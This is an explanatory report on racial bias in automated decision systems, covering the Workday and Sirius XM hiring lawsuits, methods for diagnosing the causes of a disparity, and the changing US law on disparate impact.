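A major lawsuit over hiring software involves Workday, which sells programs that employers use to collect, sort and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023 after being rejected for jobs, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

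*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), an order by the federal judge in charge of the case, sets out Mobley's allegations. His résumé lists his finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Since 2017, he had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's platform, and all of them turned him down. He sent one application to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. He also applied for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

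A long run of rejections is weak evidence about race. The plaintiffs say people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, as reported by Columbus' BIN 1230 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But one person's applications are not independent, because the same résumé goes to every employer. The run suggests that something about the applications repeatedly counted against the applicant, but it can't show whether that was race, age, experience or choice of jobs.

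#### Whether a vendor can be liable

US employment law mainly regulates employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to rewrite it. In July 2024 she rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, but held that it could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin reasoned that companies can't escape liability by handing a traditional task such as hiring to someone else.

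The law firm Seyfarth notes that this reasoning does not extend to a company that makes spreadsheets. An employer that sorts applicants with a spreadsheet has not delegated any responsibility to the company, so the company is not its agent. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly "perform a traditional hiring function of rejecting candidates at the screening stage". Whether a software maker can be sued therefore depends partly on how much of the decision is left to its software.

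Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had intended to discriminate and allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she relied on the number of rejections, their timing, and the allegation that Workday had trained its software on biased data. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin decided that Mobley's account was plausible enough to investigate, but made no finding about how the software treats Black applicants.

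Workday denies the claims. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer asks for, that they are not trained to use or identify race, and that customers keep full control of hiring. The last two points don't settle the dispute, because a race-blind tool can still produce a racial gap and people may follow its recommendations.

#### The age certification

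In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a *collective action*, which people with similar claims can choose to join. Four other plaintiffs over 40 had joined Mobley by then, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. The ruling covers only applicants aged 40 or over, though news reports sometimes describe it as a victory on bias in general. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", which was to adequately allege that Workday had applied a common system to everyone in the group.

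In July 2025 Lin extended the group to people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a set of AI features that Workday had bought. Workday objected that the features were separate products with different algorithms, and Lin left that question for later.

Sellers reports that, according to court filings, employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications while using Workday's software. This figure doesn't show how many of those applications the AI features scored, or how many would have succeeded without them.

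#### The fight over the data

The plaintiffs need to know who applied, who advanced and what race they were to calculate impact ratios. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused them two of the most useful sources of this information in May 2026, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a commentary by Maatman, Brown and Underwood from the law firm Duane Morris.

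Judge Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She ruled that Workday did not waive the privilege by revealing in a public fact sheet that the tests exist. Workday has since said publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but nobody outside the company can check that statement against the results.

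The other was the applicant data held by Workday's customers. Beeler found that Workday has no legal right to obtain the data on demand, so she could not order Workday to produce it. Some customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She encouraged the parties to find a solution, and ordered Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff.

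#### The 2026 rulings and the present position

By then the plaintiffs had added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. A March 2026 order required them to connect the California claims more closely with the state, and HR Dive (2026) reports that they responded by alleging that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools from its headquarters there. Lin accepted that argument on 22 June 2026. Workday can therefore face claims under California law from people who live and apply for jobs elsewhere, and plaintiffs don't first have to prove that the employer is liable, as Maatman and colleagues explain.

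She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans on procedural grounds, because the plaintiff had added it without permission. The claims of Black applicants continue. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. They say Workday uses data about employers' existing staff to train its software to identify desirable applicants, which Workday disputes. If the plaintiffs are right, the software could reproduce the make-up of a mostly white workforce, just as a résumé model can reproduce that of a mostly male one.

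Workday replied on 10 November, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. The case concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two companies built them from different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to set them up. It argues that a single class covering hundreds of employers makes no sense. It also asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, saying there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them.

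One of Workday's arguments suggests a useful test, which is to compare how Black applicants do relative to others at employers with the features on and at employers with them off. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. One might expect a difference if the features caused the rejections. But most applications fail at either kind of employer, so lists of failures can't show whether Black applicants do relatively worse where the features are on.

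The useful comparison is between the racial gap at employers that use the AI features and the gap at similar employers that don't. Suppose employers without the features advance 30 percent of white applicants and 27 percent of Black applicants, while those with them advance 30 and 21 percent. The gap is 3 points without the features and 9 with them, so the features may account for the extra 6. If the gap were 3 points in both groups, the features would probably not be the cause. Comparing the same employers before and after they turned on a feature would be better, because employers that choose to use AI may differ from others in many ways.

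Judge Lin will hear both sides' motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software is racially biased.

### Harper v. Sirius XM

Mobley's case is against the company that sells the software, and covers age, disability and sex as well as race. Arshon Harper, a Black applicant with experience in information technology, brought a narrower case in August 2025, when he sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in a federal court in Michigan. He alleges that he applied for about 150 jobs at the company without being hired, and that its use of screening software from the vendor iCIMS disadvantaged Black applicants.

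Harper alleges that the software relied on details that can be proxies for race, such as education, employment history and ZIP code. He claims both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and seeks to represent other Black applicants. Because he is suing the employer itself, he doesn't need to show that a software vendor counts as its agent.

His evidence problem is also smaller than Mobley's in one respect, because all his applications went to a single company, which should hold the records needed to compare Black and white applicants for the same jobs. If Sirius XM's recruiters rejected some applicants without using the software's scores, those records could also help separate the recruiters' decisions from the software's effect. Until someone makes that comparison, his 150 rejections, like Mobley's 100, show only what happened to one applicant. A claim about race also needs evidence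 of what happened to comparable applicants of other races.

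## Tracing a disparity to its cause

If Sirius XM's records show that Black applicants did worse than comparable white applicants, someone will still have to find out why, because the fix depends on the cause. Retraining the model, for example, won't close a gap that comes from recruiters who ignore its scores.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), by Barocas and Selbst, is a widely cited account of how such gaps arise. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), which summarised it for the EEOC, describes four ways a model can unintentionally disadvantage a group. An employer may choose a poor definition of a good worker, train the model on biased or unrepresentative examples, collect too little detail about some people, or use facts that correlate with race. This account covers only the steps up to the model's prediction, so anyone assessing a whole decision system must also examine the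 rule that uses the prediction to determine what service people get.

| Cause | Sign that reveals it | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of use | The gap changes greatly with the cut-off, or people with equal scores get different service | Scores and decisions |
| Target that measures the wrong thing | The score is calibrated for the target but not for a better measure of the goal | A second outcome |
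| Records of past decisions | The model agrees with past decision-makers, but one group later does better than its scores predict | Results that nobody's judgement decided |
| Inputs less accurate for one group | The model makes more errors in that group, or an input predicts differently there | Outcomes for each group |
| Inputs that carry race indirectly | The inputs predict race, and changing or removing them alters the gap | The inputs and a working copy of the model |

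### Working back from the decision

The rule of use is the easiest cause to check because checking it requires no new data about people. The assessor recalculates the selection rates from the existing scores at several cut-offs. If the gap shrinks a lot at another cut-off, and the employer had no particular reason for choosing its own, the cut-off is much of the problem. If Black and white applicants with the same score are treated differently, the cause is the people using the scores or a separate rule.

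#### The target

A model can predict its target well and still create a gap, as the medical score did. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give three reasons. The quality that the target measures may be unevenly distributed between groups, the records may measure it less accurately for one group, or it may be harder to predict for one group from the available inputs.

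One researcher spent six months as a data scientist at a large American firm and watched a team choose what its model would predict. A subsidiary of the firm sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and it wanted to send dealers better leads. The team first defined a good lead as someone a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions. It then turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that dealers were much more likely to finance people who scored above 500, so the team redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. Among the borderline cases, the best model did slightly better than a coin toss at identifying these people, and the company halted the project.

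The case Passi and Barocas studied shows how a series of practical compromises can move a target away from the original goal, even though none of them looks like a decision about fairness. An assessor should therefore ask for the targets a team rejected as well as the one it used. The study did not measure a racial gap.

Even the form of a prediction target can affect whom a model selects. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) cites research on tax audits in which predicting the amount of misreported tax selected very different people from predicting whether the amount exceeded a threshold. Suppose one taxpayer has a 10 percent chance of hiding $50,000 and another has an 80 percent chance of hiding $2,000. A model that predicts amounts ranks the first taxpayer higher, because the expected amounts are $5,000 and $1,600, while a model that predicts whether someone has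 hidden more than $1,000 ranks the second higher.

Obermeyer and colleagues turned this into a test, which compares the highest-scoring groups chosen by two models with different targets:

P(B | R > t) = P(B | R′ > t)

Here R and R′ are the two models' scores, t is a cut-off that selects groups of similar size, and P(B | R > t) is the share of Black people among those who score above it. If the two sides differ, the choice of target affects who gets the service. The test doesn't show which target is better, so the organisation still has to specify its goal.

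A company could also choose a neutral-sounding target to exclude a group. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) suggests comparing the target with the company's older records. If an employer trains its model to predict punctuality and says it values punctuality most, years of performance reviews and promotions should reflect that.

#### Past decisions

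When a model is trained to predict people's judgements, the usual accuracy tests don't show whether those judgements were biased. Suppose recruiters wrongly turned down 20 qualified Black applicants, and a model learns to turn down the same 20. A test against the recruiters' records counts all 20 rejections as correct. Barocas (2019) likewise argues in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that models trained on tainted examples appear to perform well under standard evaluation.

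The assessor needs an outcome that the recruiters did not decide, such as sales or errors on the job. If Black employees who scored 70 as applicants now outperform white employees who scored 70, the score was too low for Black applicants. Managers' ratings are a poor substitute because they are judgements too.

This check can go wrong when the data leave out something the recruiters saw. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interview badly. If interviews predict performance, the women he hires will do worse than their applications suggest. An assessor with the applications but not the interview notes would wrongly conclude that women deserved lower scores.

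#### Inputs that are less accurate for one group

An input can help predict outcomes for one group and be nearly useless for another. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a firm whose managers rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest rating. A model fitted without data on sex will use the ratings because they help predict men's sales, and it will underestimate women's sales. The assessor can detect this by fitting the model to each group separately. Here, the ratings would predict sales among the men but not among the women.

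They ran a similar comparison on real data from 4,274 white and 469 Black students in a national survey, using one model that predicted college grades without race and another that included it. They then simulated admissions in which 14 percent of the admitted students would have a grade average below 2.75. The admitted class was 7 percent Black under the race-blind model and 19 percent Black under the model that used race. School results predicted college grades differently for the two groups, so the race-blind model ranked some strong Black students among the weakest. The exact figures are uncertain with only 469 Black students, but the difference is large enough to justify looking for this fault.

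The inputs can also be too coarse. Barocas and Selbst point to employers who rely on the reputation of an applicant's college, which reveals little about the applicant's skills. Members of some minority groups attend the most prestigious colleges less often, so these employers overlook a larger share of the good candidates from those groups. Small samples cause a related problem. If a company has employed few older people in a job, a model will mostly learn what success looks like among younger workers.

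### How a race-blind rule keeps a gap

A hypothetical lender uses a model with one input, the area where an applicant lives. The lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of missing payments is below 10 percent.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Past borrowers who missed payments | 5% | 15% |
| Model's prediction for every applicant | 5% | 15% |
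| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

The lender approves 800 of the 1,000 white applicants and 200 of the 1,000 Black applicants. These selection rates of 80 and 20 percent give an impact ratio of 0.25, even though the lender treats Black and white applicants within each area alike.

If the risk in each area is also the same for both races, 7 percent of white applicants and 13 percent of Black applicants would miss payments. The cut-off turns this 6-point difference in risk into a 60-point difference in approvals. The lender approves 82 percent of the white applicants who would pay on time, but only 22 percent of the Black applicants who would.

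Suppose the lender uses the applicant's high school instead of their area. There are two schools, one in each area, and 90 percent of people in each area went to the local one, whatever their race. Of the past borrowers who went to the Northside school, nine-tenths are from Northside and one-tenth from Southside, so 6 percent of them missed payments. For the Southside school, the figure is 14 percent. The lender therefore approves everyone from the Northside school and refuses everyone from the Southside school.

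| Model's only input | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap | Missed payments among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 5% |
| School, where 90% attended locally | 74% | 26% | 48 points | 6% |
| School, where 60% attended locally | 56% | 44% | 12 points | 9% |

When the schools match the areas closely, removing the area from the model leaves four-fifths of the gap. When they match loosely, the gap is much smaller, but the model is also much less useful to the lender. In the last row, borrowers miss payments on 9 percent of loans, hardly fewer than the 10 percent that would result from lending to everyone.

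More information about each applicant would narrow the gap. If the lender knew exactly who would repay, it would approve 93 percent of white applicants and 87 percent of Black applicants, a gap of 6 points. No real credit record is that accurate, but even an imperfect one could identify many of the Southside applicants who would repay.

The legal scholar Cofone concludes in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that blocking information about race rarely protects people, because other information acts as a proxy for it.

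#### Testing for indirect encoding

An assessor can begin by trying to predict race from the inputs. In the example, a guess based on the area would be right 80 percent of the time, and one based on the closely matching school would be right 74 percent of the time. But a model may contain information about race without that information affecting the gap.

The assessor next changes an input and runs the model again. Changing an applicant's area from Southside to Northside turns a refusal into an approval, which shows that the area affects the decision. If a model has many overlapping inputs, changing one may have little effect because the others still indicate the original area. The assessor should then remove related inputs together and retrain the model. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a model keeps whichever inputs predict best, so the absence of a suspicious input from its final formula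 is weak evidence that no input is a proxy for race.

A company that finds a proxy for race still has to decide whether to drop it. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that predicted how long employees would stay in a job. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors, but left it out because of residential segregation. Other companies used the same information. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely an input must track race before it is worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

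They divide discriminatory models into those that are "too good", which accurately pick up an unequal distribution of some trait, and those that are "not good enough", which make mistakes. The invented lender's model fits both descriptions, because it accurately predicts each area's average but is wrong about most of the people it refuses. In Southside, 85 percent of applicants would have paid on time.

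### Dividing a gap among several causes

A real system may have several of these faults at once. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the difference between two groups' average scores is the sum of four parts:

gap in scores = gap in true performance + effect of the target + effect of the inputs + effect of the training

Suppose two groups of applicants would differ by 2 points in actual job performance. The employer measures performance by managers' ratings, which differ by 6 points. The best possible prediction of those ratings from the application forms gives a gap of 9 points, and the employer's model gives a gap of 10. The target therefore adds 4 points to the gap, the inputs add 3 and the training adds 1.

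The training procedure is the easiest part to check. A second team can train its own model on the same data, with the same inputs and target. If its model predicts much better, the first team either did poor work or hid something. Kleinberg and colleagues also propose feeding the training program invented data in which Black applicants perform better on average. If the resulting model still rates white applicants higher, the program is the source of the bias.

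The "true performance" term is harder to measure because nobody has a record of it. In the example, the split between its 2 points and the target's 4 would rest on an estimate, and the employer and a rejected applicant would probably disagree about it. The formula also covers only scores, not the decisions based on them. As the lender's example shows, a cut-off can turn a small gap in scores into a gap in decisions many times larger.

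### Feedback

The hypothetical lender refuses everyone in Southside, so a year later it has 1,000 new repayment records from Northside and none from Southside. Suppose a new employer has opened in Southside and only 5 percent of applicants there would now miss payments. The model still predicts 15 percent. The lender can't detect the error from its results, because they cover only people who got loans, and the model's predictions for those people were exactly right.

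A model can learn only from people whose outcomes are known, and earlier decisions determined who those people were. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the *selective labels problem* and consider it a major one that analysts often overlook.

The problem is more misleading in delivery and medicine than in lending, because the missing data appears as zeros. Repayment records are blank for refused borrowers, so a careful analyst can see that something is missing. But a patient who couldn't get an appointment has no medical bills for that year, just like a healthy patient, and a household that didn't join Prime because fast delivery wasn't available counts as a household without demand. Nothing in the data shows that these zeros result from an earlier lack of service.

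The medical loop partly corrects itself, but only after the patient has become sicker. Untreated illness often leads to an emergency visit, and the cost of that visit raises the patient's next score. A delivery company gets no similar signal from people who were never its customers.

To detect feedback, the assessor needs people who got the service for reasons unrelated to their score. Loan officers differ in strictness, for instance, so some applicants whom most officers would have refused get a loan from a lenient one. If these borrowers repay better than the model predicts, the model overestimates the risk of lending to the refused group. Where no such variation exists, the lender could approve 100 randomly chosen Southside applicants. If only 5 missed payments, the lender could be fairly confident that the old figure of 15 percent was too high.

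### Where the cases belong

The medical score is the clearest case of a target that measured the wrong thing. Amazon's recruiting tool learned from records of past hiring or past staff, and it marked down women. If Amazon's explanation is accurate, its 2016 delivery zones came from a rule of use that relied on Prime membership, which was indirectly linked to race. The gap in mortgage rates at equal credit risk also comes from a rule of use, because it arises from what lenders charge on top of the price of default risk. The gap in mortgage refusals has several overlapping causes, including less informative credit files for minority applicants and some lenders' stricter requirements. Workday's software can't be classified yet because nobody has published a measured gap.

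If the recruiting tool learned from hiring decisions, its developers, like those of the medical score, treated a record of how an institution had behaved towards people as a fact about the people themselves. Credit files have a similar weakness, since people whom lenders have avoided have had fewer chances to show that they repay.

The medical score and the delivery zones were both based on money, but their disparities had different causes. Having the medical score predict a better target than cost would have changed the hospital's list of patients. If Amazon's explanation is accurate, the company was already using the target it wanted, so better figures would not have led it to deliver to Roxbury.

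Maps of Amazon's delivery zones look like redlining maps, but the federal rules of the 1930s openly counted race as a risk, and nobody has shown that Amazon's rules did.

The racial gaps in mortgage refusals and mortgage rates are also easy to confuse. A thin credit file can help explain why a lender refuses an applicant, but not why borrowers in the same cell of the pricing grid pay different rates.

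### Three readings of the evidence

People who agree about the causes can still disagree about what the cases mean. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin sees them as the latest form of an old racial order. *The New Jim Code*, her introduction to a 2019 book, adapts the name of the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South. The term covers technologies that "reflect and reproduce existing inequities" but that people regard as more objective than the open discrimination of the past. In her account, the desire for efficiency, profit and objectivity is enough to produce them, without racist programmers plotting in secret, because designers build judgements into a system and then treat its racist results as something outside it.

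Benjamin (2019) applied this to the medical score in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary published alongside the study. She argues that the score will remain racially biased "by design" as long as it predicts cost well. In a talk at the research institute Data & Society that October, she said that designers' indifference to social reality can do more harm than malice.

Benjamin's account explains well why similar gaps appear in unrelated organisations and why leaving out race often fails to prevent them. It also fits the feedback loops, in which past exclusion becomes evidence for further exclusion. It explains less well why some systems produce no gap, or a gap in the opposite direction. Milliman's cost-based score showed almost no racial gap among the highest-scoring Medicare patients, and several recent language models favoured applicants with Black names. Benjamin doesn't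 claim that every tool disadvantages Black people, but her account does little to help an assessor predict which ones will.

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue that discrimination by people is hard to prove because people may lie about their reasons or not know them. An algorithm's developers, by contrast, have to specify a target, choose inputs and assemble training data. If they keep records of all this, an outsider can examine each choice and test how the model's decision would change if one fact were different. Kleinberg and his colleagues therefore conclude that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect and correct, provided that regulators focus on the people who build them and require companies to keep these records and open them to examination.

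The medical case strongly supports the argument made by Mullainathan and his colleagues, and he was also one of the researchers who investigated it. Because those researchers had the records, they could trace the gap to a single choice and test a different one. No one could have rerun the judgements of thousands of doctors in the same way. Mullainathan and his colleagues also argue that better predictions can help disadvantaged groups directly. In a study of New York City bail decisions, they estimated that following an algorithm's predictions could cut the number of people in jail by 42 percent without more defendants missing court, and that Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most.

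One interpretation of Amazon's recruiting tool, different from that of most commentators, is that a model that copies past hiring and prefers men reveals a bias among the people who did the hiring. A company could respond by training a new model on a better measure of performance. If it instead drops the model and returns to human judgement, as some media accounts suggested Amazon had done, the original bias may continue unseen.

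Their argument fits the disputes over access to evidence less well. The judge in the Workday case let the company withhold its own bias tests, Amazon never published the membership figures behind its delivery zones, and New York's audit law has produced few reports. They do warn that detection could become even harder without the right safeguards. But that makes their claim mostly about what algorithms could make possible, and in practice outsiders rarely get the chance to examine them for bias.

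Others hold that a gap is not bias if it reflects a real difference in risk or demand. On this view, a lender that charges more for riskier loans and a shop that delivers where its customers live are both responding to facts they didn't create. Amazon defended its 2016 delivery zones this way. In 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development similarly proposed a rule that would have let companies defend a model partly by showing that it predicted accurately. Kleinberg and colleagues accept a narrower version, that differences in the data are not by themselves proof of discrimination. They note that the average Black household has about one-seventh of the wealth of the average white household, and that accurate predictions will differ between groups whose circumstances differ this much.

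This explanation accounts for most of the raw gap in mortgage refusals and much of the gap in rates on existing loans. But it can't explain why Black borrowers got worse offers on loans when the lender didn't keep the default risk. Nor does low demand explain why Amazon excluded the two Washington ZIP codes in 2022.

The difference in cost that the medical score predicted was real, but the score still passed over sicker patients, so someone has to decide which real difference should guide the service. Feedback makes that decision harder, because earlier refusals may have caused the low demand or missing repayment record. A real difference also doesn't justify a gap of any size. Southside's applicants were riskier on average, but that amounted to a 6-point difference between Black and white applicants, and the lender's rule turned it into a 60-point one.

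## Judging whether a disparity is unlawful

A company can cause a racial gap without breaking the law. In the United States, people can challenge a gap as disparate treatment, which requires race to have been a reason for the decision, or as disparate impact, which doesn't. Disparate impact is the more useful claim against race-blind software, but the federal government has been abandoning it since April 2025.

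### Proving a racial reason

Software that never receives anyone's race can still be used for disparate treatment. If a manager tells programmers to exclude certain ZIP codes to keep out Black applicants, the reason for the rule is racial. A manager who adopts the same rule for a nonracial reason has generally not committed disparate treatment, even if the manager knows it will exclude more Black applicants.

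Few companies write down a racial reason for a decision, so claimants often rely on comparisons between similar people. Zhang and Willen found such evidence in mortgage lending, where some Black borrowers got worse offers than matched white customers of the same lender. No similar evidence shows that the developers of the medical score chose cost as the target in order to disadvantage Black patients.

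### The three steps of disparate impact

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, although employees who had got those jobs without meeting them performed well. The Court held that Title VII prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show a business necessity. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts.

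Suppose a warehouse uses software that rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than six months. The software passes 400 of 500 white applicants and 300 of 500 Black applicants. The pass rates are 80 and 60 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.75.

The rejected applicants must first identify a practice, here the six-month rule, and show that it causes the disparity. If the software combined employment gaps with fifty other facts and nobody could separate their effects, Title VII would let the applicants challenge the whole process as one practice.

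The employer must then show that the rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Suppose its older records show that 30 percent of workers with long gaps left within three months, compared with 20 percent of other workers. If training is expensive, that difference gives the employer a real reason for the rule. But 70 percent of the workers with long gaps stayed beyond three months, so a court might find the justification too weak.

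Even if the court accepts the employer's justification, the applicants can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose a paid trial shift predicts early departures equally well, and 78 percent of white applicants and 74 percent of Black applicants pass it. The impact ratio would rise to 0.95. The employer could reply that trial shifts cost too much, and courts consider cost.

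In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims. A Dallas organisation had accused Texas of concentrating tax credits for low-income housing in mainly Black neighbourhoods. The Court required "robust causality", meaning that claimants must connect a disparity to a particular policy. A borrower could not meet this requirement just by showing that a lender's Black customers paid 8 basis points more, but might meet it by tracing the difference to a surcharge in counties with little competition.

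### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order whose stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order directed agencies to make enforcement a low priority and to review pending cases and settlements. The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by a civil rights coalition, says the order also pushed agencies to seek the lifting of earlier court orders won on this theory.

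A president can't repeal a statute, but agencies can rewrite their own rules and stop bringing cases. Several of the changes concern Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money.

| Date | Federal body | Change | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Justice Department | Ends disparate-impact liability in its Title VI rules | Final rule |
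| January 2026 | Housing department (HUD) | Would remove its disparate-impact rule under the Fair Housing Act | Proposed rule |
| April 2026 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Ends disparate-impact liability in its rules for all types of credit | Final rule, effective 21 July |
| June 2026 | Office of Legal Counsel | Reads Title VII much more narrowly | Legal opinion |
| July 2026 | Health department (HHS) | Ends disparate-impact liability in its Title VI rules | Final rule |
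| August 2026 | HUD | Would do the same in its own Title VI rules | Proposed rule |
| August 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Gives up disparate-impact cases | Enforcement policy |

#### Hiring

*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the Office of Legal Counsel wants to change all three steps of the test. Claimants would have to show that the practice itself, not an outside factor, caused the disparity. Employers would only have to show that the practice was rational, convenient or helpful, and ordinary job requirements would count as job-related unless irrational or arbitrary. An alternative would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well. The warehouse would probably win at the second step without producing its records, because it is plausible that people with long gaps leave sooner.

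Former EEOC leaders object that this reading relies heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They also say the Court has repeatedly concluded that both parts of Title VII can be enforced as written.

The Office's opinion doesn't bind courts, so rejected applicants can still sue under the existing test, as Mobley and others are doing in the Workday case. *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact, Affirmative Action from Title VI Rules*, by the law firm NT Lakis, notes that the Justice Department's 2025 rule also leaves Title VII suits open. The EEOC plans to withdraw its part of the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule, but this would not abolish these claims either. The National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected effective date and says the withdrawal would not change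 how other agencies interpret the guidelines.

#### Credit and housing

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all types of loan, while the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages but not student loans or credit cards. The CFPB's new rule concerns only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the agency reasoned that the statute's phrase "on the basis of" does not refer to an action's effects. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

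Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation of the credit statute, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

HUD's proposal to rescind its disparate-impact rule would have less effect on private suits, because the Supreme Court has already decided that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. But *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) explains that the current 2013 rule also sets out who must prove what. Without the rule, courts would have to settle those details themselves.

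If a race-blind model denies a Black applicant a mortgage, the applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. For a student loan, a federal disparate-impact claim would depend on a court rejecting the CFPB's reading of the law.

#### Health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars racial discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools". The law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* says these include tools that assess health or determine eligibility, but not tools for scheduling or staffing. The definition would cover a score used to select patients for extra care.

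Under the rule, as published in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, a hospital must not discriminate through such a tool. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

A hospital therefore can't escape the last two duties just by using a tool that leaves out race. The medical score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used age and sex, so a hospital using it today would have to identify it. The hospital would also have to reduce the risk of any discrimination resulting from the tool's use, including racial discrimination, not just problems with the age and sex inputs. A tool with none of the listed inputs would still fall under the general ban, but the hospital would have no specific duty to identify it.

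This part of the rule remains in force. A federal court struck down only the provisions on gender identity in October 2025, as a June 2026 notice confirms (Federal Register, 2026). But a month later, HHS indirectly weakened the racial protection. It removed the ban on practices with a discriminatory effect from the Title VI rules, which the section 1557 rule relies on for its specific prohibitions on racial discrimination.

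LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* says the changes are limited to Title VI, so their effect on section 1557 is debatable. Individuals already could not bring disparate-impact suits under Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled them out in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). HHS says it will still consider statistical gaps, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. The racial gap in the medical score is among the best documented of any decision system, but it would be hard to challenge under federal law today without evidence of intent.

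The duty to reduce risk took effect in May 2025, but its practical effect is uncertain. The American College of Radiology noted that policy changes, a reorganisation of HHS and the removal of online guidance had made future enforcement less clear. In a letter explaining the rule, HHS did not prescribe steps for identifying risky tools, so hospitals have considerable freedom to decide what is reasonable.

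#### Retail delivery

No federal statute generally forbids a retailer from choosing delivery areas in a way that affects racial groups unequally. The Civil Rights Act's rules on public accommodations list places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, but not ordinary shops. An 1866 law guarantees people of all races the same right to make contracts, but it covers only intentional discrimination, so residents of Roxbury would have had to prove that Amazon left them out because of race.

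Consumer law offers a narrower remedy, which the District of Columbia used to obtain its settlement with Amazon. It covers only deceptive or unfair practices, so a company that announces which areas it won't serve may face little legal risk. The FTC can also bring federal cases against unfair practices. It stopped using disparate impact in August 2026, arguing that doing so exceeds its authority and effectively requires race-based decisions, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

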